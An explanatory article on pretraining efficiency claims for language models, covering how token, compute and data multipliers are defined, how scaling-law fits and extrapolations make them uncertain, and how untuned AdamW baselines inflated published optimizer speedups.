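# Why pretraining efficiency gains measured on small models often shrink in large ones

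## What a pretraining efficiency claim says

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. During this stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing, much of it from the web. This takes enormous amounts of text and computation, and researchers regularly publish changes of method that, by their own measurements, save one or the other, such as a new rule for adjusting the model, a stricter filter on the text, or a different way of scheduling the run. A pretraining efficiency claim is a statement of how much such a change saves, usually given as a single multiplier. "Twice as efficient" means that the standard recipe, called the baseline, needs twice as much text or computation to produce an equally good model.

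Most of these multipliers come from models far smaller than those leading companies sell, and many shrink when someone repeats the comparison more carefully or on a larger model. To understand why, the reader needs to know what goes into a training run and which quantity the multiplier measures.

### The parts of a training run

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often one token, and a rare word splits into several. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Small test models have around 100 million parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions or more.

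Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent, and a loss of 2.9 to about 5.5 percent. Lower is better, but the loss can't reach zero because text is not perfectly predictable. Researchers measure the loss on text kept out of training, and in most efficiency claims "equally good" means "equal loss". Scores on tests of knowledge or reasoning would be closer to what users care about, but small models do no better than chance on some of those tests (*Signal and Noise*, 2025).

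Training starts from random parameter values and proceeds in steps. At each step the program takes a batch of text, computes the loss and works out the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the parameters. AdamW is the usual one, and it serves as the baseline for Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, who write its update as follows:

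w_new = w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

Here w is a parameter, m a running average of its recent gradients, v a running average of their squares, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v keeps the steps of different parameters at a similar size even where their gradients differ greatly. The learning rate, η, sets how large the steps are. Researchers normally raise it from near zero at the start of a run and then let it decay. The weight decay, λ, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in its training text. It is usually set to 0.1, a habit that *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) traces to the 2020 recipe for GPT-3. Both η and λ are hyperparameters, meaning settings that researchers choose rather than values learned in training.

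An epoch is one complete pass over the training text. A run of 16 epochs over 200 million tokens processes 3.2 billion tokens, of which only 200 million are distinct. The random seed is the number the program uses to generate its random choices, mainly the starting values of the parameters and the order of the text. Two runs that differ only in their seed finish at slightly different losses.

Computation comes in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for the training compute C of a model with N parameters and D processed tokens is:

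C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as many operations, so the total is 2 + 4. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) introduced the rule for parameters outside the embedding tables, which convert tokens and their positions into lists of numbers. Other researchers include those tables in N, a difference that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. The difference hardly matters in a large model, but it can in a small one. With the 2020 paper's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 512 numbers per token, the main table alone has about 26 million parameters.

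The same amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated the best balance and tested it by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla ratio expresses the length of a training run as a multiple of that figure, so a model with 1 billion parameters is at 1× after 20 billion tokens and at 8× after 160 billion. Developers often go well past 1× because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Wen and colleagues put the range in use at 1× to more than 50×.

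### One result, three multipliers

Suppose a baseline reaches a certain loss after 20 billion tokens, and a new method reaches the same loss after 10 billion with a model of the same size. The token speedup is the baseline's token count divided by the new method's, which is 2 in this case.

Now suppose that the new method performs 1.5 times as much computation on each token. The compute multiplier is the same ratio in FLOP, 20 / (10 × 1.5), or about 1.33. Suppose also that the baseline used fresh text throughout, while the new method went twice over a collection of 5 billion tokens. The data-efficiency multiplier compares distinct text and ignores the computation, so it comes to 4. For a model with 1 billion parameters the accounts look like this:

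| | Baseline | New method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 20 billion | 10 billion | 2 (token speedup) |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.33 (compute multiplier) |
| Distinct tokens | 20 billion | 5 billion | 4 (data-efficiency multiplier) |

All three numbers are correct, but readers can't work out the other two from a headline that gives only one. Which number matters most depends on which resource is scarce. For a developer with plenty of text but too few chips, it is the compute multiplier. If the new method used twice as much compute per token instead of 1.5 times as much, that developer would gain nothing from it, though the token speedup would still be 2.

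Kim and colleagues are concerned with a shortage of text rather than compute. They cite estimates that the stock of web text grows by about 3 percent a year while the compute spent on pretraining grows fourfold, so they leave compute out of their measure. They divide the amount of text the baseline would need to match the new method by the amount the new method had.

The token speedup falls between the two. It doesn't require accounting for hardware, and it is close to the compute multiplier as long as the compute per token barely changes. Wen and colleagues justify using it by citing earlier work showing that careful programming can keep the overhead of more elaborate optimizers below 10 percent. With 10 percent more compute per token, a token speedup of 2 is a compute multiplier of about 1.8.

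Data filters further complicate the token count. If a filter removes three quarters of a 40-billion-token collection, 10 billion tokens remain. Only those 10 billion count toward the token speedup, but a developer who is running out of web text has to count all 40 billion.

Forecasters mostly work with the compute version. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, calls this the "compute efficiency gain". Epoch multiplies it by the compute actually spent to get "effective compute", the amount the older recipe would have needed for the same result.

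Researchers do not observe any of these multipliers directly, because two runs almost never finish at exactly the same loss. Wen and colleagues therefore train the baseline on several different amounts of text and fit a curve through its final losses, separately for each size of model:

L(D) = α / D^B + β

The constant β is the loss that a model of that size would approach with unlimited text, and α and B describe how fast the loss approaches β as the amount of text grows. They then find the number of tokens at which this curve reaches the new method's loss, and divide it by the number of tokens the new method used. Kim and colleagues do much the same for distinct text.

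This conversion turns small differences in loss into large multipliers. If a baseline's loss is 0.5 above β and B is 0.3 (both figures are illustrative), doubling its training text would reduce the 0.5 to about 0.41. A claimed speedup of 2 therefore corresponds to a loss difference of about 0.09, and an error of 0.02 in the new method's loss would change the measured speedup to 1.7 or 2.4.

### Why researchers test on small models

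Efficiency gains are measured on small models mainly because of money. Hoffmann and colleagues note that it is typically feasible to train a model of the largest size only once. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million, but warns that the estimate relies largely on the company's public statements, which are often vague. A comparison needs at least two runs, one with the baseline and one with the new method, and in practice many more, because each recipe has hyperparameters to tune. Wen and colleagues vary eight of them for AdamW alone.

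The largest models in their study have 1.2 billion parameters. At Grok 4's price per operation, the longest training run at that size would cost about $1,400, so a university budget can cover dozens of such runs.

Companies with far more money also work this way. According to *Signal and Noise*, using small experiments to predict how large models will behave is "ubiquitous". Choosing a data mixture is a typical case. Developers train several small models, called proxy models, on different blends of web pages, code and books, use the results to calculate the best proportions, and then train the large model once on that blend. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) gives the same justification, that nobody can explore all the design choices at full size. It adds that proxies may stop being useful below a certain size, because some reasoning abilities do not appear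 in small models at all.

### How wide the gap is

That longest run for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, at 8 times the Chinchilla ratio, used 193 billion tokens. By the rule of 6 × N × D, it took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question from September 2025, gives Epoch AI's largest published estimate of training compute at the time as 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, or about 360,000 times the compute of the smaller run.

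This figure is rough and could be too high or too low. The Grok 4 estimate covers all of training, including whatever followed pretraining, so the gap in pretraining alone is somewhat smaller. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B provides a firmer comparison, because Epoch AI could calculate its training compute, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from the number of parameters and the amount of text. That run still used about 27,000 times as much compute as the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

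On the other hand, the largest training runs have probably grown since Grok 4. Epoch AI still lists it as the largest known run on an overview page that links to survey data from July 2026, but the page also puts the growth of frontier training compute at roughly fivefold a year, and companies often don't disclose figures for their newest models. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an informal analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026. If that is right, the gap is a factor of more than 900,000.

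Many published experiments also use models much smaller than 1.2 billion parameters. The smallest model that Wen and colleagues use has 130 million parameters and takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train at 1× Chinchilla. Their largest run uses about 700 times as much compute, a little under three orders of magnitude more. Grok 4 used another five and a half orders of magnitude more than that. Extrapolating a trend from such experiments to the frontier therefore means extending it over about twice as many orders of magnitude as the experiments covered.

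### What could become of a small-scale gain

Papers on new optimizers have often claimed speedups of around 2× on models this small. The question is how much of that speedup a frontier developer would get.

Some of the measured gain may be measurement error. Suppose a better learning rate would have let the baseline in the worked example reach the target loss after 15 billion tokens instead of 20 billion. The token speedup would then drop to 1.5 and the compute multiplier to exactly 1. In that case, there was never a compute saving at any model size, and a more careful experiment on the same small model would have shown this.

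Some of the measured gain may be real on the small model but fade as models grow. More careful testing at one size cannot reveal this, so researchers have to repeat the whole comparison, including the baseline, on larger models and longer runs to see how the multiplier changes. For a few improvements, the gain that remains after both corrections may even be larger at the frontier than in the original test. Forecasters who apply a published multiplier to future training runs without any correction are assuming that the whole gain is real and will persist at larger scale.

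## How a multiplier can change with the size of the run

Whether a gain carries over from a small run to a large one depends on how quickly each recipe's loss falls as runs grow. Researchers describe this with scaling laws, which are formulas they fit to the final losses of many training runs. The most widely used one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it to the more than 400 runs behind Chinchilla:

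L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other five letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the runs. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even after perfect training. B/D^β, the data term, is the further loss from training on only D tokens. The exponents α and β set how quickly the two terms shrink as N and D grow. With β at 0.28, doubling D shrinks the data term by about 18 percent.

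Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.354 + 0.536, or about 2.58. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. A larger run therefore leaves less loss for a better recipe to remove. The formula applies to training on fresh text, not to runs that repeat the same text several times.

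Wen and colleagues calculate speedups from a curve that is the same law with model size held fixed, written with different letters. Their constant β corresponds to E + A/N^α here, and their exponent B corresponds to β here.

### From loss to multiplier

Suppose that the baseline and a new method train models of the same size and differ only in the data term. The baseline has the constants B and β, and the new method has B′ and β′. The new method trains on D tokens, and the baseline needs mD tokens for the same loss, where m is the token speedup. E and A/N^α appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves:

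B · (mD)^−β = B′ · D^−β′

Solving for m gives:

m(D) = (B/B′)^(1/β) · D^(β′/β − 1)

The first factor is fixed, but the second depends on the length of the run unless the two exponents are equal. The new method's speedup falls as runs get longer if it has the smaller exponent and rises if it has the larger one.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the compute multiplier as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) compute to match a baseline trained with compute C. A published multiplier is the value of f at one amount of compute, usually a small one. An improvement is scale-invariant if f is constant and scale-dependent if f rises or falls as C grows.

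### Four cases from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens

The following cases use the 2022 constants for the baseline and make the run 10,000 times longer. Researchers have since re-estimated those constants, so the results illustrate the mechanism but do not predict what any real method would gain.

In the simplest case, the new method lowers the constant B and leaves the exponent unchanged. A token speedup of 2 requires B/B′ = 2^0.28, or about 1.21, so B′ is about 338. Since β′/β − 1 is zero, D drops out of the formula and the speedup is 2 at every length.

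Now suppose that the new method also has a speedup of 2 at 1 billion tokens, but its exponent is 0.26 instead of 0.28. The speedup then changes in proportion to D^(−0.0714). When D grows by a factor of 10,000, to 10 trillion tokens, the speedup is multiplied by 0.518 and falls to about 1.04. It reaches 1 at 16.4 trillion tokens, and in longer runs the new method is worse than the baseline. An exponent of 0.30 would instead raise the speedup from 2 to about 3.9 over the same 10,000-fold increase. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend that future training methods try to increase the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues find evidence that transformers, the design behind today's language models, have a better exponent than the older LSTM networks.

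A method can also save a fixed amount of text, for example by giving the model a head start equal to 1 billion tokens of ordinary training. If a run with the method uses D tokens, the baseline needs D + 1 billion to match it, so the speedup is 1 + 1 billion/D. The speedup is 2 for a run of 1 billion tokens and 1.0001 for a run of 10 trillion.

Finally, suppose that the new method's loss is always 0.02 below the baseline's. To catch up, the baseline has to shrink its data term by 0.02:

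m(D) = (1 − 0.02 / (B · D^−β))^(−1/β)

At 1 billion tokens, the data term is 1.240, and a 0.02 reduction in loss corresponds to a speedup of about 1.06. At 10 trillion tokens, the data term is only 0.094, and the same reduction corresponds to a speedup of about 2.35.

The table lists the token speedup in each case, with the difference in loss in brackets.

| What the new method changes | 1 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | 10 trillion tokens |
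|---|---|---|---|
| Lower constant B | 2 (0.219) | 2 (0.060) | 2 (0.017) |
| Lower B, but exponent of 0.26 | 2 (0.219) | 1.44 (0.033) | 1.04 (0.0009) |
| Fixed saving of 1 billion tokens | 2 (0.219) | 1.01 (0.001) | 1.0001 (0.000003) |
| Steady loss gap of 0.02 | 1.06 (0.020) | 1.24 (0.020) | 2.35 (0.020) |

### Reading a loss gap

A steady gap of 0.02 in loss takes proportionally more text to close in longer runs, because each doubling of the text lowers the loss by less. At 1 billion tokens, doubling the baseline's text lowers its loss by 0.219, so the baseline can close the gap with a small amount of extra text. At 10 trillion tokens, doubling the text lowers the loss by only 0.017, so the baseline needs more than twice as much text to close the gap.

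For the same reason, the loss gap can shrink while a method's multiplier stays the same. The method that only lowers B has a gap of 0.219 in the short run and 0.017 in the long one, yet it saves half the text in both. Researchers who plot the loss gap against the size of the run can easily mistake this for a fading gain, so they have to convert each gap into a multiplier before they compare sizes.

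A steady gap could arise if a method makes better use of the model's parameters. If it lets a model with 1 billion parameters perform like one with 1.2 billion, then under the 2022 constants it lowers A/N^α by 0.021, no matter how much text the model trains on. If researchers then lengthen the runs at that model size, the token speedup will keep growing. If they enlarge the model instead, the gap will shrink, because the whole model-size term shrinks. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the same 20 percent advantage lowers the term by only 0.005. How a multiplier appears to change therefore depends on whether an experiment varies the amount of text, the size of the model or both.

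### Why one measurement is not enough

At 1 billion tokens, three of the four methods have the same loss and a speedup of 2, but only one of them still helps much at 10 trillion tokens.

A second measurement at 2 billion tokens would reveal the fixed saving, because its speedup would already have fallen to 1.5. The lower exponent is much harder to detect. At 2 billion tokens, its speedup would be 1.90, and its loss would differ by only 0.012 from that of a method whose speedup stays at 2. Even at 8 billion tokens, the speedup would be 1.72 and the difference in loss 0.024, about 1 percent of the total loss.

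To see whether a multiplier changes with size, researchers train a series of increasingly large models by the same rule, called a scaling ladder, and compare the new method with the baseline at each size. Even a short ladder can show the decline. Wen and colleagues measured speedups of 1.3 to 1.4 times for some optimizers on models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. When the decline is slower, the comparison depends on estimates of the scaling exponents.

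### How uncertain the exponents are

Such estimates are hard to get right, as the 2022 constants show. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a published figure, repeated the fit, and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. This also made the confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 runs. The 2022 paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone raises the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

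B is five times as large in the new fit as in the old one, but the two fits predict nearly the same loss within the range of the experiments. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, both give a loss of 2.53 when the old exponents are not rounded. The new fit's faster decline and higher E together offset its larger B. At 10 trillion tokens, the old fit gives 2.13 and the new one gives 2.21.

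The new constants also change two of the four cases. If the exponent falls by 0.02, a speedup of 2 at 1 billion tokens becomes 1.21 at 10 trillion instead of 1.04. A steady loss gap of 0.02 gives a speedup of about 8.7 instead of 2.35. A speedup that comes only from a lower B stays at 2, and the fixed saving still becomes negligible.

Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the standard error of β at 0.02, which is as large as the entire change in exponent in that example. If the exponents of two recipes were each estimated this precisely, with independent errors, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.03. Even 240 runs per recipe would therefore not be enough to reliably distinguish a lasting twofold speedup from one that almost disappears.

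Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, which compares AdamW with four newer optimizers. In more than 250 runs, they trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. They first fitted a separate law for each optimizer, and the exponent β ranged from 0.24 to 0.38. To test the stability of the fits, they refitted the laws repeatedly, leaving out one run each time. For the optimizer Shampoo, B was 96 with a standard deviation of 973.

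Taken literally, such fits can contradict each other. The estimates of β were 0.38 for AdamW and 0.27 for Muon, another of the new optimizers. By the formula for m(D), that difference alone would cut Muon's speedup roughly in half with every tenfold increase in text. But the estimates of E were 2.11 for AdamW and 1.90 for Muon, which would mean that Muon eventually reaches losses AdamW could never reach. Volkova and colleagues attribute such differences to fitted constants that compensate for one another when the runs cover a narrow range.

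Their remedy is to fit A, B, E and both exponents to AdamW and then give every other optimizer just two numbers of its own:

L = A / (ρ_N · N)^α + B / (ρ_D · D)^β + E

Here ρ_N is the factor by which the optimizer makes the model behave as if it were larger, and ρ_D is the corresponding factor for the amount of training text. They report that this form is much more stable and extrapolates with far less error. However, it assumes that each optimizer's ρ_D is constant. If an optimizer had a different exponent, the formula could not represent it, so a good fit over a short range is only weak evidence that the gain will last.

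Other research supports both possibilities. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) reports that optimizers share a data exponent of about 1/3 and differ in the constant in front, as in the case where only B changes. But Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the optimizer changes the exponent for model size. They studied random-feature regression, a simplified setting in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of random features. Under conditions meant to resemble natural language, the exponent was about 0.31 for the natural gradient method and 0.12 for plain gradient descent. The difference is large, but plain gradient descent is a much weaker baseline than AdamW, and Ramani and Jain leave open whether the effect carries over to large language models.

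Historical data have not settled the question either. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the rate of progress from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. Its main analysis assumes that better methods multiply the effective amount of text and parameters by a factor that grows each year but is the same for small and large models. Other versions let the exponents differ or change over time. On models left out of the fit, the main version accounted for about 91 percent of the variation and the alternatives for 88 to 91 percent, so the data are compatible with the same multiplier at every size but do not establish it.

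### How far extrapolations miss

Whole scaling laws are easier to check than individual exponents, because researchers can compare a law's prediction with an already trained model. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected results from 485 models and fitted more than 1,000 laws to predict the loss of the largest models in each family from the smaller ones. Their best predictions were typically off by about 4 percent of the loss.

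A 4 percent error in predicted loss corresponds to a large difference in the amount of training text. For the model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, 4 percent of the loss is about 0.10, which by the 2022 constants corresponds to a factor of 2.1 in tokens. At Chinchilla's size, 4 percent corresponds to a factor of about 10. A law with this error could predict a large model's loss well enough for many purposes but still be too inaccurate to show whether a new optimizer halves the text needed.

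Some predictions were much worse. In one experiment, Choshen and colleagues took the constants for model size from earlier work on other models and estimated the rest from smaller members of the family they wanted to predict. For Meta's OPT family, which goes up to 175 billion parameters, their predictions of the largest model's loss were off by 37 percent when they extrapolated from 8.7 billion parameters, 25 percent from 13 billion and 15 percent from 30 billion. For the OLMo family, by contrast, they predicted the loss of a model with 7 billion parameters to within 1 percent from one with 1 billion.

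A formula can fit the small runs closely and still predict poorly outside their range. In one test in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula accounted for 99.5 percent of the variation in loss, but its error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside. With a sparser selection of runs, the error far outside was about four times as large, and a formula that couples the model-size and data terms reduced it to roughly a sixth. The form of the formula is therefore another source of error. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed that the best loss at each level of compute doesn't follow a perfect power law, so projections from their smallest models differed from projections from their largest.

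Even if the formula is right, many different sets of constants can fit the same runs about equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published scaling ladders in the usual way, then searched for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well. They extrapolated the resulting curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

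Part of that spread arose because the usual fitting procedure did not find the best constants, but better fitting would not remove all of it. On an artificial ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were provably within 1 percent of the best possible fit and still differed by a factor of 74.6 at 300 times the range. These figures describe forecasts for a single recipe. A multiplier compares two, so some of the error may cancel if both curves are wrong in the same way, but nothing ensures this. The gap between most published experiments and the frontier is also much larger than a factor of 300.

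Long extrapolations can still succeed. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one model in an openly published scaling ladder called Delphi, reports a forecast that the developers registered in advance. Using 300 times less compute than the final run, they predicted the loss of a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens to within 0.2 percent. By the 2022 constants, that error is equivalent to a difference of about 7 percent in tokens, which is small enough to tell a speedup of 1.1 from one of 1.4.

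Delphi is also one of the four ladders on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found widely diverging curves. The two results are compatible. Marin's good forecast shows that its chosen curve was close to the truth at that size, but other curves that fitted the small runs equally well could have missed. Marin could check its forecast by training the large model. Someone who extrapolates a new optimizer's speedup to the frontier usually can't check it, because that would take two frontier-sized runs.

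## Optimizer speedups against equally tuned baselines

An optimizer's speedup can carry over to large models only if it was real on the small ones. For many published optimizers, much of the reported speedup came from a poorly tuned baseline. Wen and colleagues list the speedups over AdamW that earlier papers claimed for ten optimizers. The claimed speedup is about 2× for eight of them (including Sophia, MARS, Cautious AdamW and Muon), 3× for DION and 1.4× for Soap. A true 2× speedup would halve the compute needed for pretraining, yet most developers of large models went on using AdamW. When Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW as carefully as the newer optimizers, none of them came close to 2×.

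### How the optimizers work

AdamW updates each parameter separately, using an average of that parameter's gradients and a measure of their size.

Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers that convert one list of numbers into another. The gradient for a matrix is also a matrix, and it can be split into independent directions of change, each with its own strength, called a singular value. If a few directions are far stronger than the rest, they dominate the update, and the model may learn slowly along the weak ones. Matrix-based optimizers correct for this by multiplying the gradient by other matrices.

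Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, gives all directions roughly the same strength. It keeps a running average of the gradient matrix, scales it so that no strength exceeds 1, and then applies this formula five times:

X_new = 3.4445 · X − 4.7750 · (X Xᵀ) X + 2.0315 · (X Xᵀ)² X

Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. The formula keeps the directions the same and turns each strength s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After five rounds, strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 become 0.70, 0.71 and 0.70, so a direction that started a hundred times weaker than another ends up equally strong. Muon multiplies the result by the learning rate and subtracts it from the parameters. Muon updates only the matrices inside the model's layers, while AdamW still updates the embedding tables, the output layer and the remaining small parameters.

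Soap, another matrix-based optimizer, keeps running averages of how the rows and columns of the gradient vary together. It uses these averages to rotate the gradient into a new coordinate system, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back.

MARS and Cautious AdamW are closer to AdamW and still treat every parameter separately. MARS corrects each gradient by its change since the previous step, which should reduce noise. Cautious AdamW skips a parameter's update when the current gradient would move that parameter the other way. Sophia replaces AdamW's measure of gradient size with an estimate of the loss's curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes.

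### The tuning gap

All these optimizers have hyperparameters, so a measured speedup depends on the chosen settings as well as on the update rule. Suppose that better settings would let the baseline reach a given loss with g_base times fewer tokens, and the new method with g_new times fewer. Then:

reported speedup = tuned speedup × g_base / g_new

Researchers who propose an optimizer normally tune it, so g_new is close to 1. If tuning would make the baseline 1.5 times as fast, a reported speedup of 2 falls to about 1.33 against the tuned baseline. The tuning gap is the part of the reported gain that disappears when the baseline is tuned as carefully as the new method.

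Wen and colleagues found that a baseline shared by many optimizer papers sets its peak learning rate far too low. The baseline follows the GPT-3 recipe, which uses a peak rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to 2 times as fast, as large a speedup as several papers had claimed for their new optimizers against this baseline. In their own search, the best peak rate for a model with 130 million parameters at 1× Chinchilla was 0.008, about 13 times as high. Halving that rate raised the final loss from 3.529 to 3.550, a difference worth roughly a tenth of the training tokens. Training failed at four times the best rate, with a final loss of 7.8.

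A baseline's learning rate can be too low even if it was tuned. Sophia's developers tuned the rate for AdamW, but according to Wen and colleagues, the developers' program did not fully shuffle the training text, which made high rates unstable. The tuned rate suited that program but was too low for fully shuffled text. In Wen and colleagues' study, Sophia gave no significant speedup on models with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters. The first version of the MARS paper reported that AdamW improved significantly at a learning rate of 0.003.

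Giving two optimizers identical settings still biases the comparison if their best settings differ. The best weight decay in the study was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for the matrix-based optimizer Kron and 0.6 for Lion, which uses only the sign of each averaged gradient. A shared value of 0.1 would therefore favour AdamW and a shared value of 0.6 Lion.

Earlier optimizer comparisons had tuning gaps too. LAMB, an optimizer for training with very large batches, seemed to outperform Adam until 2021, when Zachary Nado and colleagues at Google retuned Adam and matched or exceeded LAMB's results. A broader comparison that year by Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, which Wen and colleagues cite as a forerunner, found that unequal tuning could account for most of the speedups claimed at the time.

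### Eleven optimizers and three rounds of tuning

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, at 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the Chinchilla ratio. They did not test every optimizer in every combination, and they tested only AdamW, Muon, Soap and Nesterov AdamW at the largest size. The training text combined web pages, code and mathematics.

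In the first phase, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, tried every value on a fixed list and kept a new value if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003. They repeated the pass through all the hyperparameters until no change lowered the loss by that much. Because this took so many runs, they did it only for the three smaller models at 1× Chinchilla and for the smallest one at 2×, 4× and 8×.

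In the second phase, which covered the longer runs of the 300-million and 520-million models, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with model size or run length. For AdamW, these were the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and warmup (the initial period in which the learning rate rises). For Muon, it was only the learning rate.

In the third phase, they fitted a formula to the best value h of each of these settings across the twelve combinations:

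h(N, D) = α · N^−A · D^−B + β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the researchers fitted the other constants separately for each setting. They used the formula to predict settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model without another full search. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size and 1× Chinchilla, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

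On models with up to 520 million parameters, the matrix-based optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, and at most 1.4 times. The optimizers that treat each parameter separately averaged less than 1.2 times. Soap, whose developers had tuned their baseline independently, came closest to its published speedup, reaching 1.2 to 1.3 compared with the claimed 1.4. The table gives the final losses of AdamW and Muon in the shortest and longest runs made at all four model sizes.

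| Parameters | AdamW, 1× Chinchilla | Muon, 1× | Difference | AdamW, 8× Chinchilla | Muon, 8× | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3.529 | 3.464 | 0.065 | 3.262 | 3.240 | 0.022 |
| 300 million | 3.264 | 3.224 | 0.040 | 3.043 | 3.032 | 0.011 |
| 520 million | 3.110 | 3.073 | 0.037 | 2.913 | 2.900 | 0.013 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.905 | 2.886 | 0.019 | 2.752 | 2.748 | 0.004 |

The speedup fell along with the difference in loss, to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon and Soap also lost their advantage over Nesterov AdamW at that size. On ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, the models from the longest runs averaged 67.15 percent with AdamW and 66.98 percent with Muon, so Muon's lower loss did not visibly improve the scores.

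The figure of 1.1 is uncertain because it rests on a difference of 0.004, barely larger than the 0.003 that the researchers treated as negligible when they tuned. An error of 0.003 in either direction would change the speedup to roughly 1.0 or 1.2. The researchers also tuned AdamW more thoroughly than the other optimizers at 1.2 billion parameters. They tried only two learning rates for Muon at 1× Chinchilla, and the higher one gave the better result, so a still higher one might have done better. They ran Soap only once at that length, and it finished at 2.940, worse than AdamW, although it was ahead of AdamW in all the longer runs. Its predicted settings may have been wrong for that run.

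*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, provides some evidence for this. It reports that controlling the size of the weights differently raises Muon's speedup at 1.2 billion parameters from about 10 percent to between 20 and 30 percent.

Wen and colleagues also fitted separate scaling laws for AdamW and Muon to 16 runs and predicted that AdamW would overtake Muon at 7 billion parameters and 1× Chinchilla. Their published constants give predicted losses at that point of about 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon. The 0.002 difference is smaller than the typical error of either fit, which is 0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon. The study therefore gives good evidence that Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow to 1.2 billion parameters, but only weak evidence that AdamW overtakes it in larger models.

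The ranking among the matrix-based optimizers is also fragile. Wen and colleagues conclude that Soap overtakes Muon in long runs, but at 16× Chinchilla the two practically tied, finishing 0.001 apart on both models they tested.

### A benchmark with different winners

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) ran a similar comparison at about the same time, in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They also tested eleven optimizers, training roughly 2,900 models and using about 30,000 GPU-hours, but got a different ranking. On their largest models, with 720 million parameters, MARS and AdEMAMix had the lowest losses by a clear margin. Neither is matrix-based; AdEMAMix is AdamW with a second, much slower running average of the gradients. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, but they found that Muon beat MARS at every model size and training length at which they compared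 the two.

The studies also disagree about Soap. When Semenov and colleagues trained models with 720 million parameters, Soap was ahead of AdamW up to about 1× Chinchilla, but AdamW overtook it in the longest run. Wen and colleagues found that Soap's speedup grew with longer training.

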